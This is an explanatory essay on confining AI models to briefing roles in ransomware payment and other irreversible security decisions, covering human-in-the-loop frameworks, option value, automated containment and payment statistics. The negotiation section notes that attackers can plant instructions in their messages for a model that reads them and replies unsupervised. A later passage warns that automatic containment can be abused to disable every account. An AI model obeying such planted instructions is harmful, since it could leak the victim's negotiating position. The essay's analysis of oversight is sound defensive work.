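# Keeping a person in charge of irreversible security decisions: AI briefings and ransom payment

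## What a briefing-only model does in a ransomware crisis

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. When an attack succeeds, someone with authority has to decide whether to pay, and money paid does not come back. Paying is one of a small class of security decisions, like wiping systems, halting a plant or telling the public, whose main effects an organisation cannot practically undo.

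A large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, can in minutes condense the technical reports, the insurance policy and the attackers' messages into a two-page summary for the decision-maker. It can also recommend an option and, if connected to the right accounts, carry it out. An organisation that uses a briefing-only model rules out both the recommendation and the action. The model sets out the facts, the unknowns, the options and their likely consequences without ranking the options, and the person or board in charge chooses.

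### The first night of an attack

Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, sketches the first night of a ransomware attack in Teiss' *The 72 hours that decide a ransomware attack*. At 2:13 on a Saturday morning, an analyst in the security operations centre, the team that monitors systems for attacks, notices a spike in failed logins. Soon a man doing inventory in the warehouse cannot reach his database, and by three the backups are failing. By dawn the leadership team is on an emergency call, and nobody knows how far the damage reaches, whether the attackers took sensitive data, or how long the company can trade without its systems. An attacker using the name Viktor has given them 24 hours. Then emails start to reach the board and the company's largest customer.

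The scene is invented, and Charosky's firm sells help with such crises. But *Guidance for organisations considering payment in ransomware incidents*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with three insurance bodies in 2024, makes the same point about pressure. Attackers know how to push an organisation into a quick decision, and the NCSC advises slowing down and reviewing the options.

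The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks* (July 2026) draws on interviews with 33 victims. Although the experience could be frightening, they weighed up their responses logically and commonly found practical ways to restore their data, often with advice from people they trusted. The vast majority refused to pay because they distrusted the offenders. The sample is small, and people who coped well may be more willing to talk about the attack. Still, the finding weakens one argument for using a model, that a panicking executive needs something calmer to do the thinking. The better argument is that the executive can think well but lacks a clear account of what is happening.

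Part of that account is what the criminals are selling. It may be a decryptor, the key and program that unlock the encrypted files, or a promise not to publish stolen data. Often it is both. Demanding payment for not publishing data is called data extortion, and it doesn't require encrypting anything. Popa (2026), in *US government body paid $1M in data-theft extortion*, describes a leaked chat and a bitcoin trail which show that a US government entity paid a group called Kairos $1 million to suppress stolen files, with no encryption involved. Companies pay too, including the Swiss defence firm RUAG, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss defence firm RUAG paid ransom to hackers* (2026).

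A brief has to treat paying for a decryptor separately from paying to keep stolen files from being published, because different facts bear on each decision. A good backup removes much of the reason to buy a decryptor, and the NCSC notes that a victim who has both may recover faster from the backup. But a backup doesn't stop attackers from publishing files they have already stolen.

Several people inform the decision-maker, who is often the chief executive. An incident lead runs the technical response and knows, or is trying to find out, which systems still work. A lawyer works out whom the company must notify and whether a payment would be legal. The insurer knows what the policy covers and can often supply specialist responders. A negotiator talks to the criminals, and according to Charosky, firms often bring one in to slow things down rather than to strike a deal. Each of these people has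 only part of the information. Their reports arrive at different times, and some contradict each other.

Help Net Security's *Building a ransomware decision tree before the call comes in* (2026) lists containment, payment ceilings, contact with law enforcement and communication as things an organisation should settle before an attack. The facts of a particular attack can't be known in advance, and a briefing-only model collects and reconciles them during the crisis.

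The NCSC asks organisations not to put options before senior people prematurely, and to give them the strongest possible evidence base. The Counter Ransomware Initiative's *CRI guidance for organisations during ransomware incidents* (2024) repeats the request almost word for word, and has the support of 39 countries and the West African bloc ECOWAS. Speed is a model's most obvious advantage, but it is of doubtful value just after the ransom note arrives. The model can produce a tidy options paper within a minute, when there is hardly any evidence to put in it.

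### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Keeping a person involved is usually called "human in the loop". *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), applies the term to AI systems in which people may give guidance, correct errors or make the final decision, which are three different jobs. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm. Other writers use "on the loop" for a person who supervises a process that runs by itself, and "off the loop" for a process with no person in it.

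Crootof and colleagues deliberately define a "human in the loop" without requiring that the person be effective. They are lawyers describing existing rules, which often put a person into an automated process without checking that they can do the job. Their definition therefore includes a chief executive who signs whatever is on the screen at four in the morning.

They also use the example of a lift to show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to move the car up and down, no human has been in the loop since the lift operators left. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Similarly, if the task is signing off a ransom payment, a person is plainly in charge. But if it includes everything from reading the first log file to listing the options, the model may have done most of the work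 before that person got involved.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort the arrangements by how much the person's input can change the result. Their plain example is a route planner:

- In trivial monitoring, the planner offers one route and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most reliable", and the driver picks one.
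- In involved interaction, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", the planner asks when the trip is, what the driver needs to bring and whether anyone else is coming, and the exchange may end with advice to take the train.

The formal version borrows from computability theory and treats the machine as a program that can consult an oracle, here the human. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the human's answer can lead the program to different outputs; the power to stop the program does not count. Trivial monitoring involves no real queries. Endpoint action involves exactly one, at the end, and the human's answer is the output. Involved interaction allows more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety, since the person has more chances to catch a mistake and to bring in their own values. But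 it also makes the process harder to predict, and so harder to explain afterwards.

Under this scheme, how much the chief executive contributes when using a briefing-only model depends on the form of the briefing. A model that tells the executive to pay and waits for a yes or no leaves him or her with trivial monitoring. The scheme fits this case imperfectly, because a veto matters more here than it does in the car. A driver who ignores the planner only goes without a route, whereas an executive who rejects "pay" has refused a ransom, which has large consequences of its own. A brief with several options gives the executive an endpoint action, and one that the executive can question and send back repeatedly comes close to involved interaction.

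*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, argues for dropping the "loop" vocabulary because it suited simpler, linear systems and now mostly provides comfort. That seems too harsh for a ransom payment, which is a single decision, slow by machine standards, made by an identifiable person. But the vocabulary isn't enough on its own, and asking what the model is allowed to do helps more.

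### Brief, recommend, decide, act

Suppose attackers demand $2 million in bitcoin from a food distributor by 6 p.m. on Sunday. They offer a decryptor and promise to delete the customer records they took. The company could give a model any of four roles.

| Role | What the model might write | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | "The attackers want $2 million by 6 p.m. on Sunday; an off-site backup exists, but nobody has tested it; the company could pay, refuse or ask for more time." | Weighs the options and chooses |
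| Recommend | "The company should pay the $2 million, because a restore will probably take longer than it can afford to stay closed." | Accepts or rejects the advice |
| Decide | "I approve the $2 million payment; finance should release it at 4 p.m." | Notices, and countermands it in time |
| Act | "I have sent the $2 million in bitcoin to the attackers' address." | Deals with the results |

The recommendation contains less information than the brief. It reduces the untested backup to the word "probably" and omits the possibility of asking for more time. Many recommendations would come with a full brief attached, but the reader would already know the recommended answer when reading it.

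An older framework helps to place these roles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over into four functions, which one can read as stages:

1. Information acquisition: here, pulling in the system logs, the state of the backups, the policy and the ransom note.
2. Information analysis: reconciling reports that disagree, and estimating how long a restore would take.
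3. Decision and action selection: settling on paying, refusing or stalling.
4. Action implementation: sending the money, or breaking off contact.

Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A briefing-only model automates much of the first two functions and leaves the last two to people. A model that recommends is in effect deciding once people stop rejecting its recommendations. Organisations may slide into this easily because recommending and deciding are different levels of automation of the same function, the third.

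Parasuraman and colleagues based the choice of level on practical effects rather than principle. They first considered how a given level of automation affects the performance of the people working with it, then how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. An irreversible $2 million payment is a good reason for caution at the third stage, but it does not settle whether people choose better when the machine stops at the second.

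Much of the research on language models for security work goes beyond briefing to recommending actions. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) describes a system that suggests response actions to security operators. The worked example in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) is a server infected with ransomware. The response plan is to unplug the network cable, then preserve the evidence and, at step four, wipe the hard drive. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) covers Nissist, a tool that suggests mitigations to reduce human intervention, and IRCopilot, which divides strategy, execution, evaluation and refinement among four model-based components. These tools mostly serve technicians in a hurry, who often want a suggested next step. But an organisation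 that buys or builds tools based on this research should expect them to make recommendations by default, and will have to remove that feature deliberately.

### Where analysis becomes selection

Removing the sentence that begins "The company should" is easy, but it may not be enough, because the analysis can still lead the reader to one option.

The list of options is the clearest example of how a brief can shape a decision. If the distributor's brief offers "pay" and "refuse", the reader will probably choose between those two. The NCSC points out that victims can sometimes get decryption keys free from third parties such as law enforcement. A model that leaves this out removes an option, even though it hasn't ranked or recommended anything. Crootof and colleagues, following the legal scholars Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, describe the same gap in European data protection law. The law restricts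 "solely automated" decisions with significant effects, but this test applies only to the last step, so it may not cover earlier automated steps that limit what the human at the end can choose.

An estimate can also effectively decide whether to pay. "A restore will take until Tuesday" is analysis, but if the distributor runs out of stock on Monday, it comes close to an instruction to pay. Similarly, if the board has fixed a payment ceiling in advance, "the demand is above the ceiling" ends the discussion. That seems unobjectionable, because the board made the choice weeks earlier. In the restore case, the choice rests on an estimate that the model produced and that perhaps nobody has checked.

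No wording removes this problem entirely, because a brief that left out every fact that could tip the decision would be useless. The difference between the second stage and the third therefore depends partly on whether the reader asks where "Tuesday" came from.

### Relying on the brief too much or too little

Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when the output is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice from a machine, such as when the board believes a false statement that a backup is intact. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, such as when the board dismisses an accurate warning that the backup is infected because it thinks the machine always gives that warning.

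Confining a model to briefing does not obviously protect anyone from either error. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight, asks that overseers remain aware of automation bias, in particular with systems that "provide information or recommendations" for people's decisions. The provision applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and a ransom-briefing tool may well not be one, but the wording is still useful because it includes information as well as recommendations. A reader can accept a wrong fact as easily as wrong advice, and perhaps more easily, since it is more obvious that advice is open to disagreement. Experiments would be needed to measure how often people do either.

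Whether confining a model to briefing keeps the judgement human is a separate question from whether it improves the decision. A chief executive might reason independently from a neutral brief and pay a ransom that a blunt recommendation would have prevented. Another might make an excellent decision that was effectively determined by what the model included in the brief.

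## Which security decisions should wait for a person

The security operations centre of a large company handles far more alerts than a board could read about, so most decisions during an attack cannot wait for the chief executive. The company needs a way to pick out the few that should, and how drastic an action feels is a poor guide because it doesn't show whether the action can be reversed. Cutting the finance director's laptop off the network at three in the morning feels drastic, but a technician can reconnect it within hours. An email to the attackers cannot be taken back, even if it is short and polite and seems harmless.

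A better test has four parts: whether the organisation can undo the act, how much that would cost, how soon things would return to normal, and who would bear the harm. Who bears the harm matters because a company may risk its own profits but has less right to risk the health or personal data of people nobody consulted.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A new forest may one day grow there and look much like the old one, but its ecology would be different. Wiping a server is similar, since a backup can restore the files but not the traces the intruder left.

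The table applies the test to eight acts that come up in ransomware attacks. The last column is a suggestion for an ordinary company, and a hospital would fill in some cells differently.

| Act | Can the organisation undo it, and how soon? | Cost of a mistake | Who bears the harm | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | Yes, in minutes | Some lost work | One employee | Software, under a standing rule |
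| Disable an account | Yes, within a day | Lost access, which is worse if a whole service runs on the account | One employee, or everyone who uses the service | Software for ordinary accounts, the incident lead for the rest |
| Wipe a server | Partly: a good backup restores files in hours or days, but not evidence | Rebuilding, and perhaps a lost key | The organisation and its customers | The incident lead, or the decision-maker if nobody has tested the backup |
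| Stop a production line | The line can restart in hours or weeks, but the lost output is gone | Potentially millions a day | Workers, suppliers and customers too | The decision-maker, except for safety stops |
| Revoke a widely used certificate | Rarely; a replacement may take days to reach every machine | Services that fail in the meantime | Customers and partners | The decision-maker, with a deputy on call |
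| Send the attackers a message | No | A weaker bargaining position, or retaliation | The organisation, and people in the stolen files | A person, for every message |
| Tell the public | No, though it can issue corrections | Needless alarm, or false reassurance | Customers, staff and investors | The decision-maker, with a lawyer |
| Pay | No | The ransom, and possibly legal trouble | The organisation, and perhaps later victims | The decision-maker |

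Even isolating a laptop can have an effect that can't be undone. The laptop can be back online in minutes, but attackers who noticed the isolation will still know that someone has found them. *I've Been Hit By Ransomware!*, a checklist from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tells victims to isolate affected systems immediately, but to coordinate the isolation and talk by phone, because the attackers may be monitoring the organisation's communications. If they notice systems being isolated piecemeal, they may release the ransomware widely before the network goes down.

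Stopping production can harm other companies, which is why the test should include the question of who bears the harm. When hackers got into the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the company responded by "proactively shutting down our systems", according to its statement in Computer Weekly's *Cyber attackers damage Jaguar Land Rover production*. Its UK factories were then idle for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The German broadcaster DW cites an independent estimate that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, and that most of the loss came from halted production at the company and its suppliers. That figure covers the whole attack, and the shutdown may well have prevented something worse, but thousands of firms bore the consequences of a decision they had no part in.

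A certificate is a file that lets other computers check that a website or program comes from the organisation. If criminals steal the secret key behind it, they can pose as the organisation, which is a strong reason to revoke the certificate quickly. But revoking it can break every service that depends on it. This is probably the hardest decision in the table to assign, because both delay and haste hurt outsiders.

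### The value of waiting

Economists have a precise account of why irreversible acts deserve extra patience. It began with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), which dealt with land and other natural assets. In the OECD's version, keeping a forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can get 320 if the forest is valuable and 140 instead of 60 if it isn't, but clearing it today removes that choice.

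Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a difference between two averages. With a cost of delay subtracted, it becomes:

*Value of waiting* = E[max V(a, θ)] − max E[V(a, θ)] − C

Here *a* is the act, θ is the fact not yet known, V is the value of the act given that fact, E is the average over the possible facts, weighted by their probability, and C is the loss from delay. The first term is the expected result of learning the fact and then choosing the best act. The second is the best expected result of choosing now. The first is never smaller than the second, because a person who learns the fact first can choose the best act for each case instead of one act for all of them. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced the uncertain benefits with their average and so missed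 the difference.

The harm from delay can still outweigh the benefit of waiting. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for business investment, which is to commit only when waiting would cost more than the expected value of the information gained.

Suppose ransomware has hit a server, and the technicians want to wipe and rebuild it. Some ransomware leaves its encryption key in the machine's memory, which empties when the power goes off. The incident lead estimates a 10% chance that the key is there. With the key, the company could unlock its files and avoid £900,000 of rebuilding. Copying the memory first would keep the server out of use longer, which would cost £60,000.

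- Wiping now carries a 10% chance of destroying something worth £900,000, an expected loss of £90,000.
- Copying first costs a certain £60,000 and saves the key if there is one.

In the formula, choosing after looking is worth £90,000 on average, wiping now is worth nothing, and the delay costs £60,000. Waiting is therefore worth £30,000 more than wiping now. It breaks even at a chance of 6.7%, which is £60,000 divided by £900,000.

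All these figures are invented, and in a real attack people would argue mostly about the 10%. At 5%, copying first loses £15,000 on average. It loses the same amount if the chance is 10% but the technicians can extract the key only half the time when it is there. The break-even chance is therefore useful in a brief, because the person deciding needs to know only whether the probability is higher or lower than about one in fifteen.

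Delay is also worthless when nobody learns anything from it, as the OECD points out. Holding back a public statement for a day makes sense if investigators are using that day to find out whose data the attackers took, but the company gains nothing by waiting if nobody is investigating.

The economic argument supports learning before acting, but it doesn't require a person to do either. Software could satisfy the formula by copying the server's memory, searching it for a key and then wiping the server. Waiting for a person therefore needs a further justification. One possible reason is that people know things about the organisation that are not in the logs. Another is that somebody should answer for harm to outsiders.

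### Attacks that move faster than people

One objection is that attackers won't wait. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they controlled to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Microsoft (2026) tells security teams to prepare for attackers and defenders who both work at machine speed. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that the same Microsoft research found AI has cut the time attackers need to steal data, find passwords and spread through a network from days to minutes. In International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026), the security expert David Kennedy describes an attack in which AI got past two-factor authentication, stole data and encrypted a company's files in 14 minutes. The incident is unverified, but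 its speed is in line with the other figures.

Some containment has to be automatic, because no company can assemble its board in 29 minutes. That objection applies much less to the decisions in the bottom rows of the table. Once the attackers have encrypted the files and stolen the data, they set a deadline of hours or days, and taking another hour to decide about the ransom rarely lets them get further into the network.

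An organisation can deal with much of the speed problem by authorising reversible steps in advance. Microsoft's Defender software, for example, can cut off a device or disable an account without anyone's approval when it detects an attack in progress. The security team can undo every automatic action, isolation expires after a time, and the customer can exempt particular devices and accounts. A person is still in charge, but makes the decision beforehand, for a class of cases and with time to think.

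Microsoft says it keeps the confidence level for these actions at 99% or higher, which means that up to roughly one containment in a hundred could affect the wrong target. This is a good tradeoff for laptops, since a mistake interrupts an employee's work for part of a morning. The same error rate would be alarming for wiping servers, but none of the automatic actions Microsoft lists destroys data.

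Fast containment can greatly reduce the damage from an attack. Microsoft (2025) reports that a ransomware attack on a global shipping company was disrupted 14 minutes after it was first observed, and that the encryption stopped 68 seconds after it began. Vendors tend to publish their successes, so this case may not be typical.

### When doing nothing is also irreversible

Waiting is not always the cautious choice. The OECD makes this point about climate policy, where both the money spent on cutting emissions and the warming caused by delay are irreversible. In a ransomware attack, encryption may spread while the incident lead tries to reach someone with authority. In a hospital, staff may lose access to records or equipment, and a patient may suffer irreversible harm.

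The formula can include this, because damage done during the delay is part of C. If copying the server's memory gave the ransomware time to reach a second server, the cost of delay might be £200,000 instead of £60,000, and the break-even chance would rise to 22%. But money is a poor measure of an injury to a patient, and during an attack nobody knows how far the damage will spread. Someone could easily justify either choice by making up a value for C.

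It is often better to take a reversible step that limits the damage and keeps the choice open. CISA's checklist, for example, tells victims to disconnect infected machines from the network, and to switch them off only if they can't disconnect them, because switching them off destroys the evidence in memory. The ransomware may keep encrypting files on a disconnected machine, but it can no longer spread from there, and technicians can still copy the memory.

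Giving authority in advance makes this kind of step possible at three in the morning. It doesn't solve everything, partly because acts that are reversible one at a time may not be reversible together. Disabling every account would stop the company, even though disabling one is trivial. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports researchers' warning that attackers could use automatic containment to do this.

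Reversing an act doesn't always reverse its effects. A technician can reconnect an isolated hospital server with one click, but that doesn't help a patient who went without treatment in the meantime. The hospital could exempt the server from automatic isolation, but Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken the protection, and this one would weaken it where the hospital has most to lose. Both options carry risks, and the people who run the wards should probably have a say in the choice.

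Sometimes every option is irreversible. If intruders reach the controls of a chemical plant, stopping abruptly may wreck equipment, while carrying on may injure someone. The organisation then needs a person with authority who will answer the phone, and a written rule for what happens if nobody does. For the worst cases, it may have to authorise an irreversible act in advance, under narrow conditions. Industrial plants already do this with emergency shutdown systems, which don't need the board's approval each time they activate.

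### What practitioners say about automating the response

Practitioners disagree about how much of this work to automate. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, all of whom had used language models. One analyst thought that acting late was riskier than letting a model misjudge an alert: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst called automated actions too risky. The two might disagree less if they went through a list of actions together, since the first analyst's example is one of the least harmful mistakes in the table.

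The heads of security in the study saw automation as unavoidable because, they said, billions of alerts come in daily. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a model for parts of the response, including triaging alerts about accounts that log in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. But most participants wanted models to assist people and not to act alone.

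One SOC manager's account supports the idea that people know things that aren't in the logs. The manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. A colleague who knew the schedule could dismiss the alert in seconds. Software that could block the transfers might have stopped the backups, which the company might need to recover from a ransomware attack. The manager also feared that a model would isolate a critical server by mistake.

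A majority also thought that models should lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is sensible for alerts, but when the model also carries out the response, a tendency to overreact is tolerable only if the response is easy to undo.

One head of security imagined telling a customer that ransomware had encrypted its files because a model made a mistake. Customers in that position "want accountability", but the head of security wasn't sure whether the analyst, the manager or the vendor would have to provide it. Naming a person in a table doesn't settle this permanently. The SOC manager with the backup problem also described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it.

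These are opinions, mostly from Western Europe, not measurements of model performance. Models have improved a lot since the first interviews, so the participants' doubts about the models' technical ability are probably out of date. Thurner and colleagues suggest that the organisational problems may last longer, and skipped reviews could even become more common as the tools improve.

### Letting a chatbot write to the attackers

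In *Don't Respond to Ransomware Attackers With AI, Experts Say*, Jackson (2025) reports that Moty Cristal and Guy Segal of Sygnia, a firm that negotiates for victims, advise against using AI to write to attackers. A language model can produce calm, fluent messages at any hour, but Cristal thinks that AI tends to miss human emotion and nuance, which can escalate the situation. A chatbot might encourage victims to use negative language or to say outright that they won't pay, both of which negotiators avoid. Attackers who feel insulted or strung along may use a back door they left behind to encrypt more systems or wipe them.

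A clumsy exchange also wastes a chance to gather information. A skilled negotiator may be able to find out what data the criminals hold, how they got in, how likely they are to publish it, and whether they would accept less money.

Cristal and Segal sell the alternative to a chatbot, and in March 2025 they offered expert opinion rather than results from a trial. Their worry about tone now seems the weakest part of their case, since a current model can stay polite, ask good questions and follow an instruction never to refuse payment outright.

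There are better reasons to keep a person in charge of the messages. A message can reveal that the company has no working backup, or commit it to a price, and no later message can undo that. The attackers can also plant instructions for the model in the messages they send. CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. A model that reads the attackers' messages, has access to the company's negotiating position and can reply unsupervised is an obvious target.

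A model could still summarise the exchange or draft a reply for the negotiator to edit and send. The negotiator's job is often to slow the talks down, so spending a few minutes reading each draft does almost no harm.

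## What a ransom payment buys, and when it is lawful

Anna Rudawski, a lawyer at A&O Shearman, told Hurley of IT Brew in 2026 that the decision to pay looks very different when a company can recover in 12 or 24 hours than when it has to rebuild everything. A decryptor is useful only if it improves on what the organisation could recover without it. An organisation that pays criminals not to release stolen data has to rely on them to keep their promise.

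### What a decryptor adds to a backup

Most victims get at least some of their files back. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders in 17 countries whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers encrypted data at 1,214 of these organisations, of which 66% restored files from backups, 48% paid and got data back, and only 2% recovered nothing. At least 14% must have done both, so paying often supplements a backup.

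Victims who paid and recovered nothing must fall within that 2%, so decryptors look reliable, but getting data back could mean all of it or a few folders. *Many ANZ ransomware victims still pay, study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 36% of payers in Australia and New Zealand said the payment had failed, in a survey by the backup company Commvault. Commvault counted a payment as a failure if the attackers did not restore access or later demanded more money, so the 36% isn't a failure rate for decryptors either.

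Even a gang that means to keep its word may supply a decryption tool that doesn't work. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) mentions coding errors in these tools as one reason some payers never recover their files.

A gang's record can also mislead. Coveware, which handles extortion cases for victims, describes a January 2020 case in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The case involved Dharma, a type of ransomware with fairly predictable outcomes at the time. The attackers stopped replying to Coveware for several weeks, then returned and said a virus had sickened their whole team. Coveware thought this was a bad excuse until the pandemic arrived, and now thinks it was quite likely true.

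Speed is often the main argument for paying. In Sophos' survey, 55% of organisations recovered within a week and 83% within a month. However, those percentages cover all 2,158 organisations, including the 41% that stopped the attack before encryption, and they don't separate payers from the rest. They can't show which route is faster, so the organisation has to make its own estimate:

*Value of a decryptor* = p × c × (T₁ − T₂)

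Here p is the chance that the decryptor works, c is the cost of a day's downtime, T₁ is the number of days recovery takes without the decryptor, and T₂ is the number with it. The formula assumes that technicians keep restoring systems in the meantime, so a failed decryptor wastes the ransom but doesn't delay recovery.

Suppose a company loses $150,000 a day, needs ten days to restore from its backup or six with a decryptor, and estimates an 80% chance that the decryptor works. The decryptor is worth $480,000. Raising the chance to 95% increases this only to $570,000. But suppose nobody has tested the backup, and there is an even chance that it is useless and the company will need 40 days to rebuild. The expected time without a decryptor is then 25 days, and a decryptor with an 80% chance of working is worth $2.28 million.

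The figures are invented, but they suggest that testing the backup is usually more informative than looking up how often decryptors work. Many victims would find that their backups work. According to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026), 69% of victims in cases handled by the consultancy S-RM could mostly restore their systems. In the Commvault survey, confidence in the backups was an important influence on whether victims paid, but a company can be confident in a backup it has never tried to restore.

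Some victims don't need to buy the key. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, a summary of research by the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, gives the example of VolkLocker, ransomware with flaws that allow free decryption in some cases.

### Whether criminals delete what they stole

In February 2024, police from several countries disrupted LockBit, a major ransomware gang, in Operation Cronos. They discovered that LockBit had kept stolen data that victims had paid it to delete. According to Coveware, many lawyers and incident responders had been recommending payment because LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises and because the data of victims who paid seldom appeared in public, which they took as evidence that it had been deleted.

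A gang that publishes data after taking money for silence will struggle to persuade later victims to pay, so it has a reason not to publish the files. It has little reason to delete them, because a hidden copy costs almost nothing to keep and may be useful later.

It also depends on the gang expecting to stay in business. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point showing that 117 ransomware brands claimed at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, 42 of them for the first time. One newcomer, Orova, listed 35 victims in August and two in September, and a gang like that has little reputation to protect.

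Other criminals may also have the data. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole millions of customer records through Klue, which supplies software to many companies. Coveware reports that someone purportedly paid to have the data deleted, and that a separate criminal group then turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data.

The secret can also get out if the gang's own data leaks, even if the gang intended to keep quiet. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes leaked internal chats that identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents private. Gangs also attack each other. In September 2026, a group called ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the leak site of its rival Cl0p and claimed to have taken internal logs.

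Nobody can say how often criminals delete stolen data, because only whoever holds an unpublished copy can know it exists. Repeat extortion is easier to count, and a survey by the security company Proofpoint, summarised by SC Media, found that 22% of the British organisations that paid a ransom faced further demands. SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining* quotes Coveware's verdict that paying to suppress stolen data has "de minimis to zero utility". This may be slightly too strong, because a few weeks of silence could help a victim that needs time to warn people at risk. But a brief should describe that as buying a possible delay, not deletion.

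The value of even a delay depends on what the attackers took. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) compares two campaigns that the security firm GuidePoint tracked. Payments traced to ShinyHunters average about $600,000 per victim in 2026. GuidePoint has confirmed no payments from the roughly 71 victims Cl0p named in its latest campaign. Cl0p took mostly engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a victim than customers' personal data would.

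Victims don't always know what data attackers have stolen. The insurer Coalition (2026) found both encryption and data theft in 70% of its ransomware claims for 2025. In Sophos' survey, fewer than 30% of the organisations whose data was encrypted said the attackers had also stolen data. The two groups of victims differ, but thefts that the IT leaders surveyed never detected may explain some of the gap. Finding no evidence of theft doesn't rule it out, so the brief should describe how far the search has got.

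### The Kairos payment

A US public body paid the Kairos group $1 million and got only a promise it could not check. Popa relies on Rakesh Krishnan's case study of the deal, written for the organisation Ransom-ISAC.

Krishnan's study doesn't name the victim. The samples that Kairos sent to prove the theft included an archive called union.rar. This and other file names point to Union County, Ohio, though neither the county nor Kairos has confirmed the link. The county found ransomware on its network in May 2025 and later notified 45,487 people that intruders had taken data including Social Security numbers, fingerprints and passport details. Kairos encrypted nothing, so "ransomware" doesn't quite describe its attack, although people often use the word loosely for any digital extortion.

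If the county was the victim, it still had to tell more than 45,000 people about the theft after paying. Whoever the victim was, the negotiation is now public because somebody leaked the chat. The payment may still have kept some files off the internet. A board in the same position would have to decide whether that chance is worth $1 million when it must notify the people affected anyway.

### Why payment rates disagree

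Recent figures for the share of victims who pay a ransom range from 14% to 54%. Most of them are compatible because they describe different groups of victims.

| Source of the figure | Whom it describes | Share that paid | Size of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | Its own policyholders hit by ransomware in 2025 | 14% | Not given |
| GuidePoint, in Hinton | 29 negotiation cases, July to September 2026 | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |
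| Coveware | Its own cases, July to September 2026 | A little over 20% | Average $1,025,278; median $400,000 |
| S-RM, in DLA Piper | Victims in its own cases in 2025 | 24% | Average $296,000 |
| Chainalysis, in Infosecurity Magazine | Victims worldwide in 2025, estimated partly from blockchain records | 29% | Median $59,556 |
| Commvault, in Tarre | Victims among 411 organisations surveyed in Australia and New Zealand | 34% | Not given |
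| Sophos | 1,214 surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% | Median $769,000 |
| Proofpoint, in SC Media | Surveyed victims worldwide | 54% (58% in Britain) | Not given |

The choice of denominator explains much of the difference between the reported payment rates. Sophos' 48% is a share of the organisations whose data the attackers encrypted. The same payers make up about 27% of all 2,158 organisations in the survey, which is close to what the consultancies report. Coveware reports that nearly 80% of incidents end without payment, but in a passage about data theft, so the figure may not cover encryption cases. In the previous quarter, 15% of its clients paid when the attackers had only stolen data.

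The groups also differ in how much help they had and how severe their attacks were. Coalition's policyholders have an insurer with its own incident response affiliate. GuidePoint's cases lean towards severe attacks, in which victims are more likely to consider paying, and many of its clients also have insurance. Its rate of just under 21% comes from six payments in 29 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample of severe attacks, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 38%.

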